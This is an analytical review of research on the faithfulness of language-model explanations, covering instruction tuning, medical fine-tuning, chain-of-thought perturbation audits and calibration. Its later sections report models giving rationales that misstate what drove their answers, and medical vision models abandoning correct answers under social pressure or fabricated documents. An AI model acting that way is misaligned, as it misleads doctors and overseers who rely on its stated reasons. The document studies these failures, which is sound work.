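McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, measured explanatory faithfulness in two general Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, which they treat as including RLHF. They used Matton and colleagues' correlation between the concepts that affect an answer and the concepts that the rationale cites, with questions from MedQA. Contrary to their expectations, the tuned versions scored higher:

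| Model | Score before tuning (90% interval) | Score after tuning (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.084 (−0.206 to 0.377) | 0.217 (−0.066 to 0.510) |
| Llama 8B | 0.019 (−0.269 to 0.312) | 0.286 (−0.010 to 0.585) |

The experiment used only 20 questions, far fewer than a reliable comparison needs, and all four intervals include zero. The uncertainty in the difference between the two versions matters more. If the scores were independent, the intervals in the table would imply a change of between about −0.15 and 0.68 for the smaller model and between −0.28 and 0.54 for the larger one. Because both versions answered the same questions, a paired analysis could give narrower intervals, but the paper doesn't report one. The published data suggest an increase but don't rule out a decrease.

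Changing the prompt moved the scores about as much as tuning did. The tuned 8B model scored 0.143 when its prompt included three worked examples and 0.418 when it explained its answer afterwards, a range of 0.275. Tuning raised the 8B model's score by 0.267. The 70B model's scores varied by 0.124 between prompts, and tuning added 0.133. Some of the variation between prompts must be noise, and some of the gains from tuning may be too.

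McMillan and colleagues also suggest that tuning may have raised the scores partly by teaching the models to follow instructions more consistently, which made their rationales easier to score but has little to do with faithfulness. The untuned models' answers often shifted a great deal when the researchers edited a question, and their rationales were longer and sometimes confusing. A second language model had to identify which concepts each rationale presented as important, which is harder when the text rambles.

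Better accuracy is a less likely explanation. The tuned 8B model answered 44% of questions correctly and the untuned 70B model 53%, yet the smaller model had the higher faithfulness score. (The accuracy figures need some caution, because the paper gives the tuned 70B model 68% in one table and 78% in another, with the same faithfulness score.)

The result still counts against Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF might conflict with faithful explanation, because if the conflict were strong, tuning should have lowered the scores. The experiment didn't test whether RLHF makes human evaluators miss more errors.

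It also doesn't contradict the result from Lobo and colleagues. The two studies measure different kinds of faithfulness and cover successive stages of training. McMillan and colleagues' small model after tuning is essentially the Llama model that Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned. General instruction tuning could make explanations more faithful, and later training on bare exam answers could undo some of the gain. Neither team followed one model through both stages with the same test.

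### Plausibility and faithfulness across six models

Evidence from inside the models also favours instruction tuning. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used activation patching, which traces how a model's internal states affect its output. They ran a question normally, then changed a few words so that a different answer became correct. Next they reran the altered question and copied in one internal state from the normal run. The effect of that state $h$ on an output $y$ is

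$$\text{effect}(h) = p_{\text{patched}}(y) - p_{\text{altered}}(y),$$

or how far the copied state restores the probability of the original output. Repeating this for each position in the text and each layer of the model produces a map of the states that matter. The researchers made one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and their faithfulness score was the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when the patterns match exactly.

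They tested Google's general model Gemma 2 in three sizes, with and without instruction tuning, on 100 examples from each of three everyday reasoning tasks. These are the scores, multiplied by 100, for common-sense questions and for identifying illogical statements:

| Model size | Common-sense questions | Illogical statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13 → 25 | −6 → 44 |
| 9 billion | 18 → 39 | 24 → 40 |
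| 27 billion | 34 → 37 | 39 → 51 |

The tuned version scored higher every time. However, the untuned models saw three worked examples in each prompt and the tuned models saw none, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of prompting. McMillan and colleagues' results suggest the difference in prompting could matter.

The choice of measure mattered too. Yeo and colleagues also applied an older test, which compares the input *words* that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. By that measure, tuning made the largest model less faithful on all three tasks, and its score on common-sense questions fell from 40 to 15. They distrust the older test because it feeds the model unnatural combinations of words. Their objection is reasonable, but the disagreement between the tests makes the size of any gain hard to judge.

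GPT-4o rated the explanations for plausibility by comparing them with human-written ones. More plausible explanations tended to come from models with higher faithfulness scores, particularly on the illogical statements. This counts against any claim that training has to sacrifice one quality to improve the other. The most likely reason is that larger and better-trained models do more things well, including both of these.

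This comparison provides only limited evidence. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample. GPT-4o, which rated the explanations, is not a domain expert, and none of the tasks was medical or legal. One of the six rating questions also asked whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not determine from the text.

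A correlation across models also doesn't guarantee that the more convincing of two explanations is the more faithful one. For the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", both the tuned and untuned versions of the largest Gemma model chose "loving couple". The tuned model explained that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment. The untuned model wrote that birth, sex and adoption are related to parents but that "loving couple" describes parents best. Most readers would prefer the first explanation, but the second scored higher on faithfulness, 0.70 against 0.56.

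### A medical model with too much confidence

None of these results comes from a model built for medical use. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) studied such a model, UltraMedical, alongside the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options and decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

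| Task | General model (95% interval) | UltraMedical (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The gap in choosing definitions is small enough to be due to chance. The gap in identifying jargon is clearer, though guessing would score 50% and neither model did well. Only one model was right on 565 items, and on 368 of those it was the general model. In 367 of those 368 cases, UltraMedical had called an ordinary word jargon, such as "tablet" or "addiction".

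UltraMedical was also overconfident. In both tasks, its high-confidence answers were correct less often than its confidence implied. Keng and Sun traced part of its poor performance to a few internal components that pushed answers towards "jargon". The general model had the same components, but they had more influence in UltraMedical. Reducing that influence raised UltraMedical's accuracy at identifying jargon from 53.1% to 56.1%.

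We can't conclude even from this pair that medical content caused the problem. Keng and Sun acknowledge that UltraMedical's training data and procedure may have had effects of their own. They tried to train a better-controlled medical version themselves, but the results were too unreliable to use. In other pairs, the effect seems to depend on the model. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that training on healthcare data lowered one small model's score on a truthfulness test by roughly a tenth and barely changed another's.

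Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration, which is a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers commonly sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its error is 0.20. Nothing in the formula refers to a rationale, so a model can be well calibrated and unfaithful, or the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues' imaginary epilepsy model would be calibrated if it gave a 60% probability and was right 60% of the time, however misleading its rationale. If it openly cited the weekday of the appointment but gave a probability of 95%, its rationale would be faithful and its confidence far too high.

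Both faults can appear in the wording of a rationale. If a model writes that a diagnosis is "clearly" right but gives it a probability of only 55%, the wording overstates the model's confidence. If the model gives it 95% but is usually wrong, "clearly" matches the model's confidence but still misleads the doctor. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found this second fault, confidence that doesn't match accuracy, in both general and medical models, and concluded that medical fine-tuning alone does not consistently fix it.

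## An audit of fourteen models on medical exam questions

The before-and-after studies each covered only a few models, most of which were not built for medical use. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published a much larger audit, which put 14 models through the same perturbation tests on medical exam questions. They did not set out to study specialization, but the audit includes a closely related general model for several of the medical ones, so these can be compared in approximately matched pairs.

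Five of the models were general-purpose: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Four were medical: BioMistral-7B, Med42-8B, OpenBioLLM-8B and Meditron-7B. Two more were trained to write long chains of thought, HuatuoGPT-o1 on medical problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill on general ones. The last three were the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other eleven were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

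The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) and the medical part of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Each model answered 200 questions from each set. Xu and colleagues then applied 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the chain of thought and 13 to the question. Including the unedited runs and some non-medical tests, the models generated about 364,000 responses.

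### Editing the question

Each edit followed a simple rule. One rule changes the patient's age, for example from 40 to 5, 12, 75 or 85. Others swap the patient's sex, turn "presents with" into "does not present with", or exchange acute for chronic and mild for severe. A rule applies only if the question contains the words it changes. The rules produced 965 edited questions per model. The negation and severity rules rarely applied, so roughly 60% of the edits must have changed age or sex.

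The model then answered the edited question from scratch. The researchers recorded whether its new chain mentioned the new fact and whether its answer had changed. They call the share of edits that produced neither response the chain-decoupling rate:

$$\text{CDR} = P(\text{chain does not register the edit, and answer does not change}).$$

The researchers had saved only the answers from the three commercial models, so the rate covers the other eleven. It was 72.9% overall and between 68% and 96% for nine of the eleven.

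| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Llama's response to the edited question about mountain sickness belongs in the largest cell, because the model chose acetazolamide again and still discussed the acute disease. Xu and colleagues interpret a high rate as a sign that the chain of thought isn't processing the clinical change at all.

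### An unchanged answer may be right

Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who live at high altitude produce too many red blood cells. But acetazolamide is a reasonable answer for it too. *The efficacy and safety of acetazolamide in chronic mountain sickness* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) pooled five trials with 137 patients and found that the drug lowered the proportion of red cells in the blood but did not clearly improve symptoms. A review, *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia*, lists it among the most effective drug treatments. Both sources are about treatment, while the exam question is about prevention, but the other options were dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem, so a doctor might well give the same answer. Llama's chain was still flawed, because it discussed a disease that the question no longer mentioned.

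Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to check 197 edited questions, and report that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, including questions that a clinician called ambiguous. Both clinicians were confident in only 60.4% of cases that the right answer had not changed. About a quarter of the sample were questions with an irrelevant sentence added, which don't count towards the chain-decoupling rate. One clinician judged 55% of the edited questions valid and the other 37%. Rules that swap words can easily make a question invalid, for example by changing "woman" to "man" in a question about a pregnant patient.

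The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer, and both judged the change harmful in 10 of them. So keeping the original answer was often right.

A reasoning chain can omit a changed clinical fact and still be faithful, though Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should include the new fact even when the answer needn't change. If changing the patient's age from 40 to 75 leaves the answer the same, age did not drive the decision in that comparison, and a faithful rationale would leave it out. A doctor might still want the age mentioned for thoroughness.

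The evidence that a chain is unfaithful is stronger if the chain gives the old fact as a reason, as Llama's did, or if the original chain cited the patient's age but the answer didn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues don't report how often either happened, so we can't tell how much of the 72.9% reflects unfaithful chains.

Edits that changed the answer should be a better test of faithfulness, because the edited fact seems to have mattered. In those cases the chain mentioned the new fact only 15% of the time (2.9 out of 19.5). This suggests that the chains are often unfaithful, though some of the changes may have had little to do with the new fact. Adding one irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that the patient recently had a dental cleaning, changed Llama's answer 26% of the time, so some answers probably changed merely because the wording was different.

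A fact can also affect an answer without appearing in the chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in everyday reasoning questions and found that a hint could affect a small model's answer partly through a chain that never mentioned it. A single response from a small Gemma model usually didn't mention a professor's suggestion, but when they sampled 16 responses to a question, at least one mentioned it nearly 90% of the time. They conclude that many such chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a doctor will usually read only one response, and won't see the influence if its chain is incomplete.

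Xu and colleagues tried to address the problem of unnamed facts by having Qwen2.5-14B judge whether each chain actually used the edit. Their original scoring rule only looked for particular words, and when one of them checked a sample by hand, about half of the "mentions" were spurious. For example, a chain could get credit for a negation edit if it used "does not" about something else. The new scoring barely changed the overall rate, which became 74.3%, but it changed some individual models' rates by more than eight points, which affects the comparison between general and medical models.

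### Damaging the chain and doing without it

To test whether the chain affects the answer, Xu and colleagues removed the final answer from a chain and edited what remained. They cut the chain in half, deleted a step, swapped two steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant remark, then had the model continue from there. Averaged over these edits, accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its original level for 11 of the 14 models, and the median change was about zero.

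However, accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, for example if damage turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Llama's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, yet 26% of its answers changed when the researchers cut the chain short, and 15% changed when they altered a number. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the order of operations in arithmetic, changed 16%. Llama's answers clearly depended on the text of the chain, but apparently not on its argument. The larger Qwen model fits Xu and colleagues' interpretation better, since an altered number or an irrelevant remark changed at most 1% of its answers.

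Some of the damage was also very mild. The rule for changing a number applies to any number in the chain, so it could alter the 2 in "Step 2" rather than a potassium level. After a cut, the model still had the whole question and could work out the missing steps again.

Nine of the models also answered without writing a chain. Asking for one lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. The effect was within a point either way for Gemma, the larger Qwen and Med42, but Llama lost 12.1 points. These results show that the chain did not help, but they don't show that it had no influence, because Llama's drop means that many of its answers changed.

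Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found a similar loss in the smallest version of MedGemma. Asking for a chain of thought lowered its accuracy on MedMCQA from 47.6% to 41.9%, turning 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right. In one case the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. Other losses may be due to unfinished chains, because the researchers stopped each response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked it wrong if they could not extract an answer.

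Llama's loss in the audit is hard to reconcile with other results. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a chain on three of the audit's four question sets, and it scored 65%, 58% and 75%. In the audit, it averaged 51% across all four. Lobo and colleagues found that a chain raised the accuracy of the slightly older Llama-3-8B on MedQA by 11 points. The audit's prompt or its method of extracting answers may have put Llama at a disadvantage.

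The more modest finding, that chains often add little on these exams, is easier to believe. Zhan and colleagues point out that many medical exam questions test factual recall, such as the one about mountain sickness. When they let models decide whether a question needed a chain, accuracy was never more than three points lower than when models always wrote one, and in one case it was nearly six points higher. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so these exams are a poor place to look for reasoning that affects the answer. A chain might matter more for a question about a patient with several interacting illnesses.

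### Decorative and unfaithful chains

Xu and colleagues call the chains largely "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the final answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling them unfaithful, because an unfaithful chain must also misdescribe what did cause the answer.

The chain in Lobo and colleagues' wrist case may have been decorative but faithful, since the tenderness it cited could have been the real reason for the cast. If it had cited a finding that did not affect the answer, it would have been both decorative and unfaithful. A chain can also be unfaithful without being decorative, for example when a model reasons step by step to an answer but leaves out the hint that determined its starting point.

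Some chains are decorative only in part. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step matters by slightly changing the numbers in it and observing the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, and averaged the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|E_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |E_{\text{altered}}(s)|\,\right).$$

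Deleting a step, as Xu and colleagues did, may have no visible effect if other steps duplicate it, even when that step could support the answer alone. Their test could therefore miss some reasoning that the model was using. Altering the earlier steps helps to reveal these duplicated steps.

Even by this more generous measure, more than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems had almost no effect. Kimi-K2.6 is far larger and newer than the open models in the audit, so decorative reasoning is not limited to small models. But its chains also included steps that mattered, and Zhao and colleagues tested mainly mathematics.

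To show that a decorative chain is also unfaithful, researchers need to know what caused the answer. They could trace the causes inside the model, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, found no clinical study that had done this. The review also warns that if the answer changes after an edit, that does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

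The order of the answer options is one influence on a model's answer that researchers can detect without examining the model's internals. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, shuffling changed MedGemma's answer 59% of the time. Asked which artery is not a branch of the external carotid, MedGemma correctly chose option B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. When that artery was moved to position A, the model still chose B. An explanation of the second answer that discussed only anatomy would be unfaithful, however professional it sounded.

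### General and medical models

On a simple average, the medical models did slightly better than the general ones, but only because of Meditron-7B. The medical models' mean chain-decoupling rate was 70%, against 79% for the general models. Meditron's rate was 26%, and without it the medical average is 84%.

Meditron's low rate isn't a good sign, because the model answered only 24% of questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and changed its answer after 61% of the edits, usually without mentioning them. Leaving it out is reasonable, but an average that switches from better to worse when one model is removed is very weak evidence about the effect of medical training. The difference also nearly vanishes when Qwen2.5-14B judges the chains by meaning, with averages of 83% for general models and 84% for medical models without Meditron.

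BioMistral and OpenBioLLM raise the medical average because they wrote chains of only about 21 words, compared with about 160 across the panel. Chains that short leave little room to mention anything. Physicians also seem unlikely to find them especially convincing, so these two models provide little evidence about rationales that are persuasive but unfaithful.

### Pairing medical models with their relatives

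Pairs are more informative than averages, provided the models really are related. HuatuoGPT-o1 is the best case, because Chen and colleagues built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other matches are looser:

- BioMistral started from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, as Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) report in *BioMistral*, and the audit used version 0.3 for comparison.
- OpenBioLLM-8B started from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1, according to Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B* page.
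- Med42-8B exists in versions built on Llama 3 and on Llama 3.1, as Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Med42-v2*, and Xu and colleagues don't specify which one they tested.

Meditron started from Llama 2, which was not in the audit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a useful extra comparison because its developers trained a Llama model to reason at length without specializing it in medicine.

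The last column below shows how often the chain mentioned the new fact when an edit changed the answer.

| Model | CDR, by word matching | CDR, by model judge | New fact mentioned when the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (general) | 79.9% | 80.5% | 18% |
| BioMistral-7B | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 71.9% | 77.7% | 24% |
| Med42-8B | 68.1% | 66.8% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 88.9% | 88.9% | 10% |
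| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 79.5% | 70.9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (general) | 50.9% | 48.4% | 17% |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM do much worse than related models, as expected given their very short chains. Of the two medical models with proper chains, Med42 has a lower decoupling rate than Llama by either scoring method. The other, HuatuoGPT-o1, looks worse than Llama when the score depends on matching words and better when it depends on meaning, probably because it often paraphrases. If the chain-decoupling rate were a good measure of faithfulness, these comparisons with Llama would be evidence against the claim that specialization doesn't improve faithfulness.

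The last column shows the opposite pattern. When the answer changed, all four medical models mentioned the new fact less often than their general relatives did. This outcome is more closely tied to faithfulness, but the figures depend on the unreliable word-matching rule. Med42's shortfall is small enough that it could be due to chance, and HuatuoGPT-o1's very low figure may partly reflect how often it paraphrases.

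DeepSeek-R1-Distill's low decoupling rate also needs careful interpretation. It is the lowest in the table mainly because the model changed its answer after 36% of the edits without mentioning them.

When the researchers cut the models' chains short, HuatuoGPT-o1 also kept its answer after at least one of three cuts on 93% of questions, compared with 87% for Llama. This test is easy to pass because the mildest cut left three-quarters of the chain in place. But the result is consistent with the model's training, since Chen and colleagues' reward did not measure whether the answer depended on the chain.

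Xu and colleagues also told the four medical models, but not the general ones, to reason as board-certified physicians and to state when the evidence was insufficient. This difference in prompts could account for some of Med42's attention to the edits.

### Med42's accuracy and its use of evidence

Med42 was the most accurate of the four medical models. It answered 66% of questions correctly, ten points above the average for general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues found no matching gain in how well it used evidence. They measured this with a sensitivity score,

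$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}F_{\text{meaningful}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - F_{\text{irrelevant}}\right),$$

where the two values of $F$ are the shares of answers that change after clinically meaningful edits and after irrelevant ones. Med42 scored 0.53 and Llama 0.50, which is the score of a model that reacts equally to both. Instructing a model to make its answer follow from its written reasoning didn't help either. When Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, the score stayed at 0.51.

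A model that never changes its answer also scores 0.5, even if the original answer is right every time. A sensible doctor might score little better on these questions than a model that ignores the evidence. But a more direct comparison leads to much the same conclusion about Med42. Removing a random sentence from the question changed Med42's answer 42% of the time, and adding an irrelevant sentence changed it 26% of the time, a difference of 16 points. For Llama the difference was 15 points.

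Med42's ten-point lead in accuracy also exaggerates what its medical training achieved. In Christophe and colleagues' published results, averaged over the same four question sets, the version built on Llama 3 scored about one point above its base model, and the version built on Llama 3.1 scored very slightly below its base. In the audit, Med42 scored close to its published average, but Llama scored 16 points below its own. HuatuoGPT-o1 also scored lower in the audit, at 55%, than in Chen and colleagues' own tests, where it averaged 71% on three of the sets. Much of Med42's lead over Llama therefore seems to come from how badly Llama did when it wrote a chain. Medical training may have added little to Med42's accuracy, so the audit can't show that a large gain in medical skill came without a matching gain in faithfulness.

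The audit gives some support to the claim that specialization does not make explanations more faithful, since no medical model clearly outperformed its related general model on every measure. The support is weak because the paired models are only loosely matched and the main measure counts some faithful omissions as failures. Other comparisons of medical and general models test the use of evidence more directly. The audit provides no evidence that specialization makes rationales more persuasive. Its two clinicians judged edited questions and changed answers, and nobody asked them whether Med42's reasoning chains were more convincing than Llama's.

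## Medical and general models when evidence is removed or altered

One way to test whether a model used a clinical fact is to delete the fact and ask again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes such a test on two medical models and four general ones, partly to find out whether medical training makes explanations more faithful. Each model answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the main clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time and recorded whether the answer changed. The score is

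$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}.$$

In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Of the five concepts it cited, removing the heart defect, "DiGeorge syndrome" or "hypoparathyroidism" changed its answer, while removing the facial features or the mother's substance use did not, so the score was 3/5, or 0.6. But DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's own conclusions. The published description of the case mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

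| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness score | Least share of identical runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 87% | 0.23 | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 55% | 0.28 | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.25 | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 0.28 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82% | 0.33 | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 0.13 | 9% |

The medical and general models both average about 0.25, so the scores show no sign that medical training helped or hurt. This is weak evidence, though, because the six models come from different developers, differ greatly in size, and don't include the general models that the two medical models were built from. The paper also reports no statistical comparison of the two groups.

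### Answers that change without any deletion

The last column of the table matters because a model that wavers will sometimes change its answer even if a deletion has no effect. The researchers asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the responses, and OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer 73% of the time on average. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that give answer $i$, then

$$P(\text{two runs agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max},$$

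so two runs of the same unedited question would disagree at least 27% of the time. OpenBioLLM's score of 0.28 is hardly any higher. If the deletion runs had the same randomness, its score could be almost entirely noise. MedGemma's answers were much more stable, so most of its 0.23 probably reflects real effects of the deletions. Subtracting the last column from the scores would put MedGemma second, behind DeepSeek's model. This correction is rough, because the column gives only a minimum, but it's enough to make the ranking in the table unreliable.

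Noise may also explain why correct answers had lower faithfulness scores than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40). The researchers suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that models' answers vary more on questions that are harder for them. Across all models and questions, faithfulness scores fell as answers became more consistent (correlation −0.47).

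Easy questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a blood test would probably make the same diagnosis without the chest pain. Citing the pain would still be honest, but this test would count it as a reason that didn't matter. The test also doesn't penalize omissions, so a rationale that left out the patient's sex could still get a perfect score even if sex had affected the answer.

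MedGemma's reasons were less stable than its answers. It gave the same answer in 96% of runs, but its lists of key concepts overlapped by only 7% on average. Some of the low overlap must be due to wording, since its full explanations remained similar in meaning. Still, a doctor who asked the same question twice could get the same diagnosis with a noticeably different list of reasons.

### Editing what a model wrote about a scan

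Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited the model's reasoning instead of the question. They tested two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, on questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. After each model wrote its reasoning and an answer, GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the reasoning to support a different answer. For example, if LLaVA-Med had written that the heart appeared enlarged, the edited text might describe a heart of normal size. The researchers then checked whether the model switched to the answer the edit implied.

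They presented the edited text in two ways. In one condition it appeared in the prompt as evidence, with an instruction to rely on it alone. In the other they inserted it into the model's own response, as if the model had just written it, and let the model finish with an answer. These are the shares of yes-or-no and similar short-answer questions on which the answer followed the edit:

| Model | Edited text presented as evidence | Edited text inserted as the model's own reasoning |
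|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Random variation can't explain these results, because Bhowal and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' responses, and rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers. Both models' answers therefore depended on the content of their reasoning, at least when the edited text was already in place. This is better evidence that medical models use their reasoning than anything in the audit of exam questions.

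But many of the edits nearly stated the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and a sentence describing a normal heart almost answers the question of whether the heart is enlarged. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med followed the inserted reasoning 86% of the time and MedGemma 74%. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med followed it 17% of the time and MedGemma 47%, although these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, respectively. Editing an early step in a long argument would be a harder test.

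A model that relies on its written reasoning can also be easier to mislead. MedGemma answered 71.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the researchers presented its own unedited reasoning as evidence, and 47.6% when they presented a version edited to contain false findings. It had the scan both times, so a model that checked the text against the image should have rejected more of those findings.

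### The same finding from a radiologist or a student

Bhowal and colleagues also kept the edited text the same and changed only its stated source. They dropped the instruction to rely on the text and counted how often each model's answer changed:

| Stated source | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence", with no person named | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |
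| A senior radiologist | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student | 25.3% | 42.5% |

MedGemma deferred slightly more to the senior radiologist than to the student. The 3.6-point difference is unlikely to be chance, because its answer changed only with the radiologist's label on 15 questions and only with the student's on one. LLaVA-Med deferred to both about equally.

LLaVA-Med was least likely to change its answer when the prompt described the finding as its own. Bhowal and colleagues attribute all the variation in its results to this label, but naming either the radiologist or the student as the source also lowered the rate by at least 11 points. The model gave the answer implied by the edit 16% of the time when the prompt called the text its own finding, compared with 73.5% when the text was inserted in its response. Labelling text as a model's own reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for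 inserting it in the response.

Both models are medical, so these results can't show whether medical training makes a model more deferential. Studies that include general models give conflicting answers. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion to each question, attributed to a patient, a doctor or a medical student. LLaVA-Med gave the suggested answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the general model LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on a different language model. LLaVA-Med's rate barely varied across nine kinds of suggestion, so it seems to have repeated the suggestion regardless of who made it. Yuan and colleagues blame low-quality medical training data, which they think left such models poor at following instructions.

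*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models abandoned correct answers under social pressure. Medical models did so 70.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.3% for openly available general models, and the paper concludes that medical fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Its most closely matched pairs of models don't support this. When told that a senior consultant disagreed, MedGemma-4B changed 62.8% of its correct answers and Gemma 3 of the same size changed 68.8%. LLaVA-Med changed 60.6% and the general LLaVA-7B 64.1%. Across all seven kinds of pressure, the two medical models averaged 66.1% and their general counterparts 65.3%. The overall gap therefore comes mostly from comparing different model families. MedDr was the least deferential medical model in *EchoBench* but the most deferential in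 this study.

A model's written comments on the evidence can also be misleading. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user dispute correct answers about scans and, in half the conversations, attach a fabricated prescription. MedGemma-4B gave up at least 97% of its correct answers in every condition. Without a warning that the documents were synthetic, there were only nine conversations in which it rejected the prescription in writing and kept the right answer, and it later gave up that answer in all nine.

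The clearest mismatch between explanation and answer came from a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It had correctly answered that a scan showed both kidneys. It then wrote that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but changed its answer to "No" in the same reply. Its explanation supported its original answer, so a model can be unfaithful in this way without medical training.

### Worse choices and richer descriptions

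*Med-CMR* (Gong, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides matched pairs. It is a benchmark of about 16,700 multiple-choice and 4,000 open-ended questions about medical images. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general model, graded the open-ended answers out of 100.

| Medical model and its general base | Multiple choice: medical, general | Open-ended: medical, general |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B and Gemma 3 4B | 14.9%, 26.0% | 32.1, 28.1 |
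| MedGemma-27B and Gemma 3 27B | 28.9%, 37.1% | 31.5, 35.4 |
| Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3%, 31.1% | 40.9, 34.0 |
| Lingshu-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 30.5%, 33.4% | 43.0, 41.2 |

All four medical models were worse than their base models at choosing an answer, but all except MedGemma-27B scored higher on open-ended questions. Gong and colleagues read samples of the responses and found that the medical models often overlooked subtle details in the image, or jumped from a few obvious features to a typical diagnosis. Their open-ended answers often used richer medical language, even when they missed fine details.

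This does not test whether specialization improves persuasion without improving faithfulness, although it looks a lot like an example. A fluent, specialized description might well impress a radiologist even when the model is worse at picking the right interpretation, but nobody asked radiologists which explanations they found convincing. Choosing wrong answers more often also doesn't make a model's explanations less faithful, and nobody altered the images or the reasoning to find out what drove the answers.

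The scoring also gave little credit for style:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{coherence}} + 4\,s_{\text{visual}} + 4\,s_{\text{correct}}}{10}.$$

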